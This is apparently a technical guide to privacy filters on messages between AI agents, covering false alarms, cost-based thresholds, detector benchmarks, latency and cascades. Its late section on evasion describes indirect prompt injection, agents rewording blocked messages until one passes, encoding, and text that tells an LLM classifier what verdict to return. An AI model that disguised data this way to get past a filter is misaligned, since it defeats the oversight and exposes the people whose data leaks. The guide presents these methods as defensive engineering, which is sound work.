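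A developer therefore needs a large sample of harmless messages from the system itself. Even if a filter raises no false alarms on 1,000 of them, its FPR could be as high as 0.3%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against impersonation, advises measuring false alarms on the deployment's own harmless traffic and reporting precision for a range of base rates, because the true base rate is rarely known. It also suggests checking only the interactions where a mistake would do serious harm, which raises the base rate among the checked cases. For agents, this could mean running the strictest checks only on messages from agents that can open patient records.

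The harmless sample should include personal data that the recipient is allowed to have. *ReCoPII* (2026) includes such data in its synthetic test set, where each mention is labelled MASK or KEEP, and a detector that marks a KEEP mention raises a false alarm. In the hospital example, John Smith's name and phone number would be KEEP.

### The cost of each error

A filter with 8.7% precision can still be worth using if a missed violation is expensive enough. Let p be the probability that a message contains a violation. Blocking the message does damage only if it was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

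```
p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)
```

Suppose that a leaked password does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, because an intruder could use it immediately, while a false alarm only makes the agent send a corrected message. The filter should then block at any probability above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. By contrast, leaking a business phone number from a company's website does almost no harm, but the recipient may be unable to finish its task without it. If a false alarm here does four times as much harm as a miss, the filter should block only above 4/5, or 80%.

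These estimates of harm are invented, but the rule works with rough ones. If leaking the password were only 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would still be 1%. At a precision of 8.7%, blocking on every alarm makes sense for passwords but would be a bad mistake for business phone numbers. A single threshold for all categories would either let passwords through or remove phone numbers that agents need.

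Masking one number usually does less damage than blocking the whole message, so a filter can use a lower probability threshold for masking than for blocking.

Detectors also make more errors in some categories than in others. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) tested several on descriptions of road accidents. Presidio's precision was 100% on emails, 88% on phone numbers and 51% on names. Home addresses were difficult to detect because the descriptions contain many street names that aren't part of a home address. A prompted Gemma model found 89% of the home addresses with 61% precision, while a stricter workflow found 64% with 100% precision.

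For every 100 home addresses, the Gemma model finds 25 more than the workflow but raises about 57 false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed address is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. F1 can't settle this because it doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), a study of private data in models' written reasoning, partly addresses this by weighting F1 by risk.

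### Patterns and scores

A regex returns a match or no match, so it has no threshold. The developer instead chooses between patterns, such as the narrow and broad ones for SSNs, and can apply the cost rule to that choice by checking a sample of saved messages that only the broad pattern matches. If 20 of 100 such matches are real SSNs, the broad pattern is worth using as long as a missed SSN is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. In a warehouse's messages, perhaps one in 10,000 of these matches would be a real SSN, and the narrow pattern would be better.

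NER models and LLM classifiers can return scores, but a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% probability of a violation. Scores are calibrated if about 90% of the messages that score 0.9 are violations, and likewise for other scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, especially under attack. Those models are old and were tested on detecting harmful content, so the error may be larger or smaller in a current privacy filter. A developer should still check whether a model's scores are calibrated before using them in the cost rule.

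The study found that temperature scaling helps. This method converts each score to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and divides by a constant that the developer fits on labelled examples. A score of 0.99 has log-odds of about 4.6. Dividing by 2 gives 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. Scaling doesn't change how the messages rank, so the filter gets no better at separating leaks from harmless text. For developers without labelled examples, the study recommends contextual calibration, which uses an input with no real content to estimate the model's bias towards one verdict, then corrects for it.

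Even a calibrated score becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a set in which half of the messages are violations. On that set, a score of 0.9 means the odds of a violation are 9 to 1. In live traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, the odds before reading the message are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. Under the costs above, that is still high enough to block a possible password but far too low to block a business phone number.

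A developer can choose an acceptable false positive rate and find the threshold that produces it on real messages. The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, as long as violations tend to score higher than harmless messages.

### Cisco's detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

Hsu and Berlin of Cisco set thresholds this way for their 141-million-parameter encoder and three larger models. Their encoder detects 12 categories: bank accounts, bank routing codes, credit cards, driver's licences, emails, IP addresses, medical licences, passports, patient IDs, phone numbers, SSNs and tax numbers. The larger models were NVIDIA's GLiNER (445 million parameters), a GLiNER2 model from Fastino (307 million) and OpenAI's Privacy Filter (1.4 billion by their count).

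The researchers ran each model on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose users agreed to share them. For each model and category, they chose the lowest threshold at which the model wrongly flagged that category in at most 0.1% of conversations. They then measured recall on two synthetic benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron. Nine categories had comparable labels. Each cell gives recall in per cent under the researchers' new labels, followed by recall under the benchmark's original labels:

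| Benchmark and category | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy: credit card | 97.6 / 95.5 | 68.5 / 57.3 | 56.8 / 41.6 | – |
| AI4Privacy: driver's licence | 90.9 / 30.6 | – | 72.3 / 18.5 | – |
| AI4Privacy: email | 99.9 / 100.0 | 98.3 / 98.3 | 98.2 / 98.3 | 99.0 / 99.0 |
| AI4Privacy: passport | 96.7 / 74.0 | – | 82.5 / 19.7 | – |
| AI4Privacy: phone | 90.4 / 79.7 | 80.8 / 74.3 | 93.5 / 88.6 | 94.8 / 95.3 |
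| AI4Privacy: SSN | 92.3 / 23.7 | 49.4 / 12.6 | – | – |
| AI4Privacy: tax number | 85.4 / 39.4 | 63.7 / 24.3 | 39.5 / 11.0 | – |
| Nemotron: routing code | 99.9 / 99.4 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 62.8 / 62.3 | – |
| Nemotron: credit card | 99.7 / 99.6 | 99.7 / 99.9 | 97.5 / 97.4 | – |
| Nemotron: email | 99.8 / 99.7 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 98.6 / 98.6 |
| Nemotron: IP address | 98.6 / 99.9 | 72.1 / 99.5 | 65.2 / 92.2 | – |
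| Nemotron: phone | 99.5 / 99.6 | 98.9 / 99.1 | 91.5 / 91.6 | 86.6 / 86.8 |
| Nemotron: SSN | 99.1 / 99.4 | 97.9 / 98.9 | – | – |
| Nemotron: tax number | 96.9 / 99.0 | 92.9 / 99.9 | 84.7 / 87.5 | – |

All four models find nearly every email. The Cisco detector's large leads are on AI4Privacy's identity, tax and card numbers, which the other models often put in the wrong category. It does worse than two of them on AI4Privacy's phone numbers. It is also weaker in non-European languages. On card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels include, it found at least 96.9% in each of six European languages but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

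The comparison slightly favours the Cisco detector even under the original labels, because the researchers counted false alarms on WildChat by their own definitions. A model trained on other definitions could produce more false alarms and so be given a stricter threshold. The researchers measured false alarms on chatbot conversations and recall on synthetic text, neither of which consists of messages between agents.

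The limit of 0.1% applies to each category separately. If a filter uses all 12 and their false alarms fall on different messages, it could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of messages.

Hsu and Berlin also report that raising the limit on false alarms from 0.1% to 0.5% increases their detector's recall on AI4Privacy's SSNs from 92.3% to 97.0%. In 100,000 messages of which 100 contain an SSN, the higher limit would catch about five more SSNs and raise up to 400 more false alarms. It is therefore worthwhile if a leaked SSN does more than about 85 times as much harm as a false alarm. For phone numbers, at the base rate of 0.41% found in WildChat, the same change adds about 11 false alarms for each extra number caught, which is far too many if most of the numbers caught are business numbers.

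Choosing a threshold on unlabelled traffic is harder. If a developer treats every alarm as false and allows alarms on only 0.1% of messages, the limit can force the detector to miss real cases. For example, if 0.41% of messages contain a phone number, even a detector with no false alarms would have to miss about three-quarters of them. Several of the larger models also gave the maximum score of 1.0 to more than 0.1% of conversations, so no threshold could keep their alarms within the limit.

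### When the labels change

The labels alone account for the 69-point gap in the Cisco detector's recall on AI4Privacy's SSNs, because recall falls when more of the strings it ignores are labeled as SSNs. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 numbers as SSNs, but only 25 have any context that identifies them. A detector that finds 23 of those 25 and ignores the rest has a recall of 92% if only the 25 count as SSNs and 23% if all 100 do.

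In five AI4Privacy categories, 59 to 86% of the positive examples are marked positive only in the original labels. A word that names the category, such as "passport" or "SSN", occurs in 54.2% of the examples that both sets of labels mark positive, but in 0.24% of those marked positive only in the original labels.

On Nemotron, the new labels mostly add items. The original labels treat an IP address inside a web address as part of the web address, while the new ones also mark it as an IP address. The Cisco detector's lead over the two GLiNER models on IP addresses grew from less than eight points with the original labels to 27 and 33 points with the new ones. NVIDIA trained its model on Nemotron, so the model probably learned not to mark these addresses as IP addresses.

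Missing labels can also lower measured precision. According to Hsu and Berlin, OpenAI had an LLM review items that Privacy Filter had marked but AI4Privacy's labels omitted. The LLM accepted about 10,000 of them, all of which had counted as false alarms under the original labels.

A recall of 90% in one paper and 40% in another therefore doesn't show which detector is better, even if both papers use the same texts. Uppala gives Privacy Filter an F1 of 0.559 on Nemotron. On the same dataset, Hsu and Berlin report that it found 98.6% of emails and about 87% of phone numbers. Both results can be right because Uppala's score covers more types and requires exact boundaries. Comparisons within one study are safer. The Cisco detector beat NVIDIA's on AI4Privacy's SSNs under both sets of labels, although the size of the lead changed greatly.

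For an outbound filter, the new labels may not be better. If an agent leaves out the word "SSN", the recipient may still know what the number is. The 92.3% doesn't count a miss on such a number, because it isn't an SSN under the new definition. Flagging every bare number would raise far too many false alarms, so checking numbers against the values in the patient's record is a better way to catch these.

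### False alarms in a workflow

Conversations with many turns give a filter many chances to make a mistake. *PII-TRACE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for detecting personal data in such conversations. Hsu and Berlin cite it as evidence that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag far too much harmless traffic. They set their own thresholds on WildChat to address this problem.

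In a workflow, one false alarm can stop a whole task. If a task takes 20 harmless messages and the filter has a false positive rate (FPR) of f, the chance that it blocks at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^20, which is 18% with an FPR of 1% and 2% with an FPR of 0.1%. This assumes that the errors are independent, but in practice they probably cluster because agents repeat the same order number or name. Fewer tasks then fail, but each of those fails repeatedly.

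The sending agent may try again after its message is blocked. If a regex has matched an order number, every retry that contains the number fails too, and each attempt requires another model call. Failures caused by masking are harder to notice, because the message still arrives and the recipient may act on what is left. A scheduling agent that receives a placeholder instead of a phone number might book the appointment without any way to confirm it.

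*CAPID* (2026) shows that more selective masking reduces this damage. Its synthetic dataset labels whether each personal detail is relevant to a user's question. Masking based on relevance kept answers significantly more useful than existing anonymisation methods did, as judged by an LLM. Small models trained on the dataset judged relevance correctly only 79% of the time, though GPT-4.1 mini did so 68% of the time.

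Sending every alarm to a person prevents some failed tasks but creates a lot of work. With 100,000 messages a day, a base rate of 0.1% and an FPR of 1%, reviewers would see 1,094 alarms a day, of which 95 are real. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 36 hours a day. Reviewers who dismiss more than ten false alarms for each real one are likely to start approving messages without reading them.

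Operators may also switch the filter off because of false alarms. Future AGI's *Evaluating LLM PII Detection (2026)* describes a chatbot that blocks a customer for writing "I forgot my account number", after which the product team abandons the filter. This is a vendor's scenario, given without data, but the incentive is real because a failed task is easier to notice than a leak. A developer can reduce the risk by first running a new rule in warning mode, counting its false alarms on live messages, and letting it block messages only once the count is acceptable.

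## Latency, cost and running filters in sequence

An outbound filter holds each message until its check finishes, so every check lengthens the task. A regex adds almost no time, while an LLM classifier can add as much as another step by an agent. Developers therefore often use a faster filter to select which messages go to the LLM. This avoids most of the delay, but the first filter may fail to select most of the messages the LLM would have caught.

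### Measured delays

Averages hide slow calls, so engineers report latency as percentiles. Half of all calls finish within the median (P50), 95% within P95, and 99% within P99.

| Filter | P50 | Slow calls | Hardware | Text | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 0.20 ms | P95 0.49 ms | Workstation, CPU only | Résumés, 523 characters on average | Yashwant and colleagues |
| spaCy's NER plus regex | 13.48 ms | P95 17.10 ms | Same | Same | Yashwant and colleagues |
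| Presidio for names, regex for the rest | 30.23 ms | P95 43.42 ms | Same | Same | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Presidio | 37.59 ms | P95 49.96 ms | Same | Same | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Regex | – | P99 0.02 ms | Not given | Payment fields | Stantchev |
| Presidio with spaCy | – | P99 5.73 ms | Not given | Payment fields | Stantchev |
| Cisco's detector | 19.9 ms | – | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Chatbot conversations, short to long | Hsu and Berlin |
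| Fastino GLiNER2 | 26.6 ms | – | Same | Same | Hsu and Berlin |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 76.5 ms | – | Same | Same | Hsu and Berlin |
| Privacy Filter | 173.9 ms | – | Same | Same | Hsu and Berlin |

Comparisons between the three tests are unreliable. Presidio's slowest calls on payment fields were several times faster than its typical call on résumés, although both tests used the same spaCy model. Payment fields are shorter than résumés, and the computers probably differed. Stantchev also ran 50 warm-up calls before timing, which excluded the slow first calls. His P99 comes from 200 calls, so it depends on the slowest two or three.

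In one test, restricting Presidio to names cut its median latency by only 20%, because the full spaCy pipeline still ran, including a grammar parser that name detection doesn't need. Running only the NER component cut the median by 64%. Searching for fewer types of data saves little time, as Stantchev found that each extra Presidio pattern adds less than a millisecond. Stantchev also found that the three most common types alone gave 94.6% of the recall of all six.

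The number of parameters is also a poor guide to speed. Privacy Filter uses only 50 million parameters on each token, but it took almost nine times as long as Cisco's detector, which has 141 million. Privacy Filter's speed gives a rough idea of how fast a small guard model would be, since OpenAI adapted it from a language model that writes text. But a guard model of similar size that writes out its verdict would probably be slower, because Privacy Filter labels all the tokens at once.

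A prompted LLM writes its verdict one token at a time, so its delay depends heavily on the answer's length. Yashwant and colleagues give a median of 9,120 ms for the LLM calls in a representative workload. Those calls do the main work of an application, and a filter's verdict should take less time. At 100 tokens a second, a 100-token list of verdicts would take one second, plus the time to read the prompt. The calculations below assume one second for an LLM classifier, which a developer should replace with a measurement. A one-word verdict would be faster, but Wang and colleagues' test suggests that the model would then miss more.

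### Load time and capacity

A filter has to load its patterns or model before its first check. In the résumé test, loading took 0.8 ms for regex, 5,021 ms for Presidio, 1,417 ms for the design that used Presidio only for names, and 1,699 ms for spaCy's NER component with regex. The last two would probably take longer to load from a fresh start, because the researchers ran all the designs in one process and Presidio had already loaded the shared software.

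This loading delay hardly matters for a long-running service, which loads its filter once. It does matter if a system starts a new process for every worker agent and each process loads its own copy of Presidio, because a worker that sends a single message would then wait five seconds for a check that takes 38 ms. Running one shared filter service avoids this problem.

Running costs depend on how many messages each GPU can check per second. Ten million messages a day is an average of 116 a second. At the rates Hsu and Berlin measured with eight texts per batch, Cisco's detector would need two of their GPUs, Fastino's model four, NVIDIA's nine and Privacy Filter twenty. Cisco's detector also fits more easily on a GPU that already runs another model, because its memory use peaked at 0.33 GiB, while the others peaked at between 5.8 and 11 GiB.

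A CPU alone can be fast enough to detect names. Yashwant and colleagues estimate that one core can check about 74 résumés a second with spaCy's NER component and regex, or 27 with Presidio. If the messages were as short as the résumés, two cores running spaCy and regex, or five running Presidio, could handle the same average traffic. Busy periods would need more capacity under any of these designs.

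### A workflow of 40 messages

Suppose that agents exchange 40 messages one after another, and that each message takes a 9,120 ms model call to write. The calls take about 365 seconds in total. Multiplying each filter's median by 40 gives a rough estimate of the added time:

| Filter | Added time for 40 messages | Increase over the model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | 0.008 s | 0.002% |
| spaCy's NER plus regex | 0.54 s | 0.15% |
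| Cisco's detector | 0.80 s | 0.2% |
| Presidio | 1.5 s | 0.4% |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 3.1 s | 0.8% |
| Privacy Filter | 7.0 s | 1.9% |
| LLM classifier, at an assumed 1 s | 40 s | 11% |

Speed is therefore a weak reason to choose regex over NER in such a workflow. The percentage increases would be larger with faster agents. If each model call took one second, Privacy Filter would add 17% to the total time and the LLM classifier would double it.

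False alarms can add more delay than the checks themselves. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter wrongly blocks 0.4 of the 40 messages on average. If the sending agent needs one more model call to replace each blocked message, that adds an average of 3.6 seconds, more than twice the total time for Presidio's checks.

Running several checks on a message in parallel saves little time when one of them is much slower than the rest. Regex, Privacy Filter and the LLM classifier take 1,174 ms per message in series and 1,000 ms in parallel, or 47 and 40 seconds over the whole workflow.

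Checking different messages at the same time can save much more time. When a coordinator sends 40 requests to 40 workers at once, the LLM classifier adds about one second if the service accepts 40 simultaneous calls. Privacy Filter on a single GPU saves almost no time this way, because at six texts a second it still needs 6.6 seconds to check all 40.

Slow calls matter more as the number of messages grows. If delays are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 checks exceeds its P95 is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%, and the chance that at least one exceeds its P99 is 33%. A coordinator that waits for all 40 workers is delayed by the slowest check, so P99 matters as well as the median.

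### Unions and gated cascades

A union runs every filter on every message and flags a message if any filter flags it. A gated cascade runs the LLM only on messages that a cheaper filter has flagged, and the LLM's classification is final.

The two arrangements give very different results on contextual values such as diagnoses. On messages between agents, the rules and NER used by Ogundoyin and Ikram found 36.0% of these values. Suppose that a cheap filter with this recall takes 13.48 ms and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. The LLM behind it has 90% recall, a false-positive rate of 1% and a delay of one second. Apart from the 36% and the 13.48 ms, these figures are invented. For 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 disclose a contextual value, the results would be:

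| Arrangement | Violations caught | False alarms | LLM calls | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter alone | 36 | 4,995 | 0 | 13 ms |
| LLM alone | 90 | 999 | 100,000 | 1,000 ms |
| Union, run in parallel | 94 | 5,944 | 100,000 | 1,000 ms |
| Gated cascade | 32 | 50 | 5,031 | 64 ms |

The last two rows assume that the filters make independent errors, so for recalls r₁ and r₂, the union catches a fraction 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) of the violations and the cascade catches r₁r₂. If the errors are related, the union could catch from 90 to 100 violations and the cascade from 26 to 36.

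The cascade is fast and cheap and raises almost no false alarms, but it can catch at most 36 of the 100 violations because the LLM never receives the other 64. Improving the LLM's prompt or buying a better model would achieve very little. The mean delay is also misleading, since 95% of messages take 13 ms and the rest take over a second.

The union catches four more violations than the LLM alone, but it raises nearly 5,000 more false alarms. A developer can avoid most of these extra false alarms by using the other filter only for what it detects precisely, such as hyphenated SSNs, and leaving values that depend on context to the LLM.

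How much the LLM catches depends heavily on what the gate looks for. A regex would match the SSN in the test message, and if the gate then forwards the whole message, the LLM can also catch the mention of antiretrovirals. A gate could instead forward every message that contains a person's name, which would send the LLM more diagnoses but also most of a hospital's traffic. That gate would still miss a follow-up message that said only "He has stopped his antiretrovirals".

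Gating suits structured identifiers better. Hsu and Berlin propose their detector as a first scanner for all traffic, so that slower stages process only a small set of candidates. This reduces recall only slightly for the types of number the detector usually finds. An LLM could then judge whether a phone number belongs to a patient or a business, a decision their detector deliberately leaves to later stages.

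The detector also has a gate that decides which types of information a text contains. The gate removes similarly formatted numbers that belong to other categories, which lets the span detector use a lower threshold and recover more real identifiers. It saves no time because it runs in the same pass as the span detector.

### Why filters miss the same things

Stantchev's results show how wrong it can be to assume that filters make independent errors. On his payment requests, regex had a recall of 62.5% and Presidio had 83.4%. Using both would raise recall to 83.5% at most, because regex found no names, so it couldn't recover any that spaCy missed, and could add only the one phone number Presidio missed. If their errors were independent, the combined recall would be 93.8%.

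Filters that depend on the same clues tend to miss the same values. A number without a label is harder to detect for a regex that requires "SSN", for an NER model and for an LLM, so running all three can still miss it.

Defences can be closer to independent when they work on different things. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, a 2025 paper on agents that deal with outside parties, combines a defence that converts messages from outside agents into a structured format with one that makes the user's data less specific. Privacy attacks succeeded 88.51% of the time with neither defence, 29.33% or 20.67% with just one, and 7.77% with both. If the two effects had been independent, the rate with both would have been about 6.9%, so the defences overlapped only slightly.

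A developer can measure the overlap by running all the filters on the same labelled messages and counting the violations that every filter misses. Multiplying recall figures from separate benchmarks can't give this number.

### Gating by recipient, channel or source

A gate can send a message to the LLM based on who will receive it, how it travels or what data the sender has opened, rather than on its text. In the hospital, the LLM could read everything the records agent sends to the scheduling agent and skip messages between two agents with the same access to records.

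Recall then cannot exceed the share of violations that travel by the checked routes. If these routes carry 5% of the messages but 95% of the contextual leaks, an LLM with 90% recall would catch about 86 of 100 violations with 5,000 calls. The gated cascade above makes almost the same number of calls but catches 32. The advantage depends on how concentrated the leaks are, which a developer can estimate by checking a random sample of messages from the unchecked routes.

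The recipient isn't always known. Of the seven channels that Ogundoyin and Ikram monitored, only messages between agents and reads from shared memory identified the recipient. Tool calls, logs and saved files can expose a value without identifying who will read it. Filtering on those channels has to be based on the channel instead, for example by checking everything written to a shared log.

Gating by source requires the system to track which agents have seen sensitive data. Once the records agent has opened a patient's file, its later messages need checking even if they don't name the patient. If it tells a billing agent the diagnosis, the billing agent's later messages need checking too.

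Software can help find the risky routes before deployment. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) describes an analyser for Python programs. It parses the source code to list the program's classes, functions and imports. An LLM then labels sensitive data and classifies each handoff between agents by whether it carries data or instructions. The analyser produces a report on how the program builds, routes and emits text. A developer could use this report to choose which handoffs the LLM classifier should read, although source code can't show what a model will write at run time.

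Filtering at the source can also reduce what later checks have to catch. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, a data filter between the personal database and the assistant applies rules for the task to the database's answer, and the assistant receives only the result. Messages from outside agents never reach the filter, so they can't influence it. A records agent with such a filter might receive only John Smith's name and phone number for a booking. It then couldn't leak his diagnosis, but it also couldn't use the diagnosis for a legitimate purpose during that task.

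### The Multi-Agent Firewall

*Multi-Agent Firewall Architecture for Privacy Protection of Sensitive Data* (García Cuesta, Mateo Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián, 2026) describes an open-source system that combines several of these methods. It mainly protects what people and programs send to LLMs, and the "agents" in its name are the parts of the filter.

A browser extension and a proxy first intercept the traffic, including ordinary web requests and connections that stay open. The text then enters a pipeline that runs deterministic detectors and uses an LLM to analyse the text's meaning. The pipeline also checks for leaks of proprietary code, and developers can add components, such as a defence against hidden instructions. Organisations can configure the layers to balance cost, delay and depth of detection.

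The best configurations reached an F1 of 94.93%, which could mean a recall of about 91% and a precision of about 99%, or the reverse. A filter with 91% recall would miss nine times as many secrets as one with 99% recall. An organisation can't expect the same F1 from a cheaper configuration.

Ogundoyin and Ikram point out that such a firewall decides whether content may leave a perimeter, not which agent inside it may have the content. To use the design between agents, a developer would have to add rules for each recipient. A proxy would also miss messages that agents in the same program pass to each other without using the network.

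### When a check takes too long

A filter needs a time limit, because an LLM service can be slow or unavailable. If the limit passes without a verdict, the filter can fail open (deliver the message unchecked) or fail closed (hold or block it).

Stantchev's filter for personal data fails closed, meaning that it blocks the payment if it raises an error. He argues that a wrongly blocked payment only causes a delay, while a name sent to an outside company can't be taken back. A later stage checks for duplicate payments using a shared store. If the store times out, the check uses a list in the system's own memory instead. This is better than no check, but it is weaker than the shared store if several processes make payments, because each process's list would contain only its own payments.

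Nightfall AI, which sells data-protection software, says filters should have a 99th-percentile latency below 100 ms and complete 99.9% of requests. Privacy Filter's median latency in Cisco's test exceeded 100 ms. Nightfall also warns that products that "fail fast" when they can't keep up may miss sensitive data, though it has an interest in making rival products look slow. Its latency limit is meant for conversations with customers, and agents that spend nine seconds writing a message can tolerate a much slower check.

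A filter that completes 99.9% of its checks on 100,000 messages a day still leaves 100 messages a day without a verdict. If one message in 1,000 contains a violation and the failures are random, failing open would let through about one unchecked violation every ten days. The failures are unlikely to be random, though, because a long forwarded history takes more time to check than a one-line request. It also usually contains more personal data, so the messages that time out may be the riskiest.

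When a filter returns no verdict, the threshold rule, which weighs the harm of a leak against that of a false alarm, can still determine whether to hold or deliver a message. The best estimate of the probability of a violation is then the base rate on that route. If a leak is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the filter should hold the message when this rate exceeds about 1%. It would hold messages on a route where 2% contain violations and deliver them on one where 0.1% do. If the cheaper filters have finished, their results can refine the estimate.

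If the filter holds messages when a check times out, the time limit shouldn't be too tight. A limit set at the classifier's P99 latency would interrupt about a third of 40-message workflows at least once. The filter can retry the check before giving up, and it should tell the sending agent that the check timed out. If the agent gets the same notice as for a forbidden message, it may resend the message without harmless details that the recipient needs.

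## Rewording and deliberate evasion

A filter can miss a secret because an agent innocently reworded it or because the sender disguised it. A disguise requires a sender that works against the filter, such as an agent controlled by an intruder or an honest agent that has read planted instructions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that a user asks to summarise emails about a project. In one email, an attacker tells the assistant to send some of the user's mail to an outside address. Planting instructions in text that an agent will read is called indirect prompt injection.

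A sender that rewords a message innocently isn't reacting to the filter, so recall on a sample of ordinary messages is a fair guide to how much innocent rewording the filter will catch. It is a poor guide to how the filter will handle a sender that looks for forms it misses. A filter with 95% recall on ordinary messages could miss every message from an attacker who has found one gap.

An agent can evade a filter without intending to. When the filter blocks a message, the agent usually rewords it and tries again so that it can finish its task. If the filter catches 90% of the ways to word a forbidden fact and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Developers should therefore limit the number of retries and have a person review the message after two or three blocks.

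### How each kind of change affects the filters

The table shows what to expect from the way each filter works. Researchers have measured only some of these combinations.

| Change | Innocent cause | Regex | NER | LLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters or spacing | Text copied from a PDF | Often misses | Often misses | Usually copes |
| Encoding | An attachment or web address | Misses | Misses | Unreliable |
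| Another language | A patient who writes in Hindi | Finds formats, misses labels | Depends on its training languages | Copes with common languages |
| Paraphrase | An agent retells a record | Misses | Mostly misses | Copes best |
| Value split over several messages | A follow-up message | Misses | Misses | Misses if it reads one message at a time |
| Text that instructs the classifier | A quoted web page | Unaffected | Unaffected | Can obey it |

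A regex compares characters, so the narrow SSN pattern fails if a word processor has replaced the hyphens with longer dashes. Unusual characters also give an NER model tokens that were rare in its training data. *Mind the Gap* tested detectors on noisy and informal text. Rules failed on non-standard formats, encoder models failed on unfamiliar forms and item boundaries, and LLMs confused the types of data and gave unstable output. None of the designs tested was reliable for every category.

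Encoding rewrites text in other characters by a fixed rule, as email software does with attachments, so the words and numbers that a regex or NER model would detect no longer appear. An entropy rule may flag a long encoded string, but it can't distinguish an encoded medical record from an encoded picture. An LLM may recognise the encoding and even decode a short text, though ordinary software decodes text more reliably.

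Translating a message doesn't change the format of an SSN, but a pattern that requires the word "SSN" will miss it. Detection by NER models can drop much more. Hsu and Berlin tested Fastino's GLiNER2 model on card, driver's licence, passport and tax numbers that both sets of labels marked. It found 68% of them in English, 28% in Hindi and 26% in Telugu.

LLMs have their clearest advantage in handling paraphrase. Ogundoyin and Ikram have a model rewrite sensitive remarks and then check the result with an LLM judge. When the model changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", the judge still gave it a score of 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.5, which is sensible because the recipient would still learn of a legal dispute. But the judge also passed some rewrites that contained the protected value word for word, so the researchers added an exact-match check after the judge,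 which caught these cases.

Only an LLM classifier can be swayed by arguments or instructions in a message, because it reads the message together with the policy. The message might include a claim that someone has already approved its content, or an instruction to return a particular verdict. The SSN pattern matches the number regardless of the surrounding text. An NER model doesn't follow instructions either, but a false description can mislead it. For example, under Hsu and Berlin's definitions, a number formatted like a payment card number doesn't count as one if the text calls it an order number. A regex with a Luhn check would still flag it.

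A developer can make an LLM classifier harder to mislead by passing it the message in a separate field marked as data. Giving the classifier no tools and a fixed list of verdicts limits the damage if it follows instructions in the message, but its verdict can still be wrong. It is safer for a regex match to override an ALLOW verdict from the LLM, at least for patterns that raise few false alarms, such as those for API keys with a fixed prefix.

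### Normalising and decoding the text

A filter can undo many changes to characters before it looks for a match. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines a conversion called NFKC that replaces many variants with a common form. It turns the wide digits used in East Asian text into ordinary digits, and non-breaking spaces into ordinary spaces.

Before Hsu and Berlin search benchmark texts for words such as "passport", they apply NFKC, convert the text to lower case and replace everything except letters and digits with spaces. They do this to study labels, but a filter could do the same. The SSN in the test message would become "123 45 6789", which the broad pattern matches and the narrow one doesn't, so the developer has to write patterns for the normalised text.

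NFKC doesn't change long dashes, many invisible characters or similar-looking letters from other alphabets, so a filter needs extra rules for them. It also doesn't change Hindi digits. In Python, `\d` matches those digits, but in Go it matches only 0 to 9, so the same pattern can give different results in the two languages.

Replacing similar-looking letters would damage genuine Greek or Russian text, so the filter should search a normalised copy and deliver the original if it finds nothing. To mask a match, it must also record which original characters produced each part of the copy, because normalisation can change the length of the text.

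The filter decodes text in common encodings, checks the result, and repeats the process if it finds another encoded layer. It needs limits on the number of layers and the size of the output, because a small compressed file can expand enough to overload the filter. It can't decode encrypted text without the key, or a private code that two agents have agreed on.

The filter can hold whatever it can't read. Ogundoyin and Ikram's system applies a similar rule to uncertain detections, protecting them by default if it knows the recipient. Holding unreadable content disrupts some routes more than others. A records agent doesn't need to send a scheduling agent an encrypted file, so holding one does little harm. Agents that exchange scans or signed documents would trigger the rule constantly unless the developer listed the file types allowed on that route.

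### Known values and planted markers

A filter that searches for values on record misses any that the agent copies wrongly. In traces from eight agent frameworks, Ogundoyin and Ikram compared names, phone numbers, account numbers and similar values with the originals. Only 48% of the values they could check were correct, ranging from 26% to 87% across frameworks. A completely wrong number discloses nothing, but a number with one wrong digit may reveal almost as much as the original.

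A canary is a made-up value that a developer plants in real data to reveal copying. A hospital could add a fictional patient with a unique identity number to its database. No task concerns this patient, so a message containing the number shows that an agent has passed on data it had no reason to use. False alarms are very rare if nothing else contains the number. A different canary in each database would also show where the data came from.

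Canaries are good at revealing bulk copying, but they don't protect John Smith, because an agent that opens only his file never sees the fictional patient. A paraphrase of the fictional record would also go undetected, because it would leave out the canary number. Ogundoyin and Ikram, whose detector looks for canaries in its exact-matching stage, found that some canary-like strings were hard to distinguish from agent names, so a developer should choose a format that no agent name uses.

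### Schemas and checks over several messages

Fixed message schemas leave less room to disguise information. A yes-or-no field carries one bit, and a choice from eight options carries three, while a free-text field has no such limit. The filter still needs to check the content of narrow fields, because a field for a ten-digit phone number can hold a nine-digit SSN. It can compare the entry with the phone number in the patient's record.

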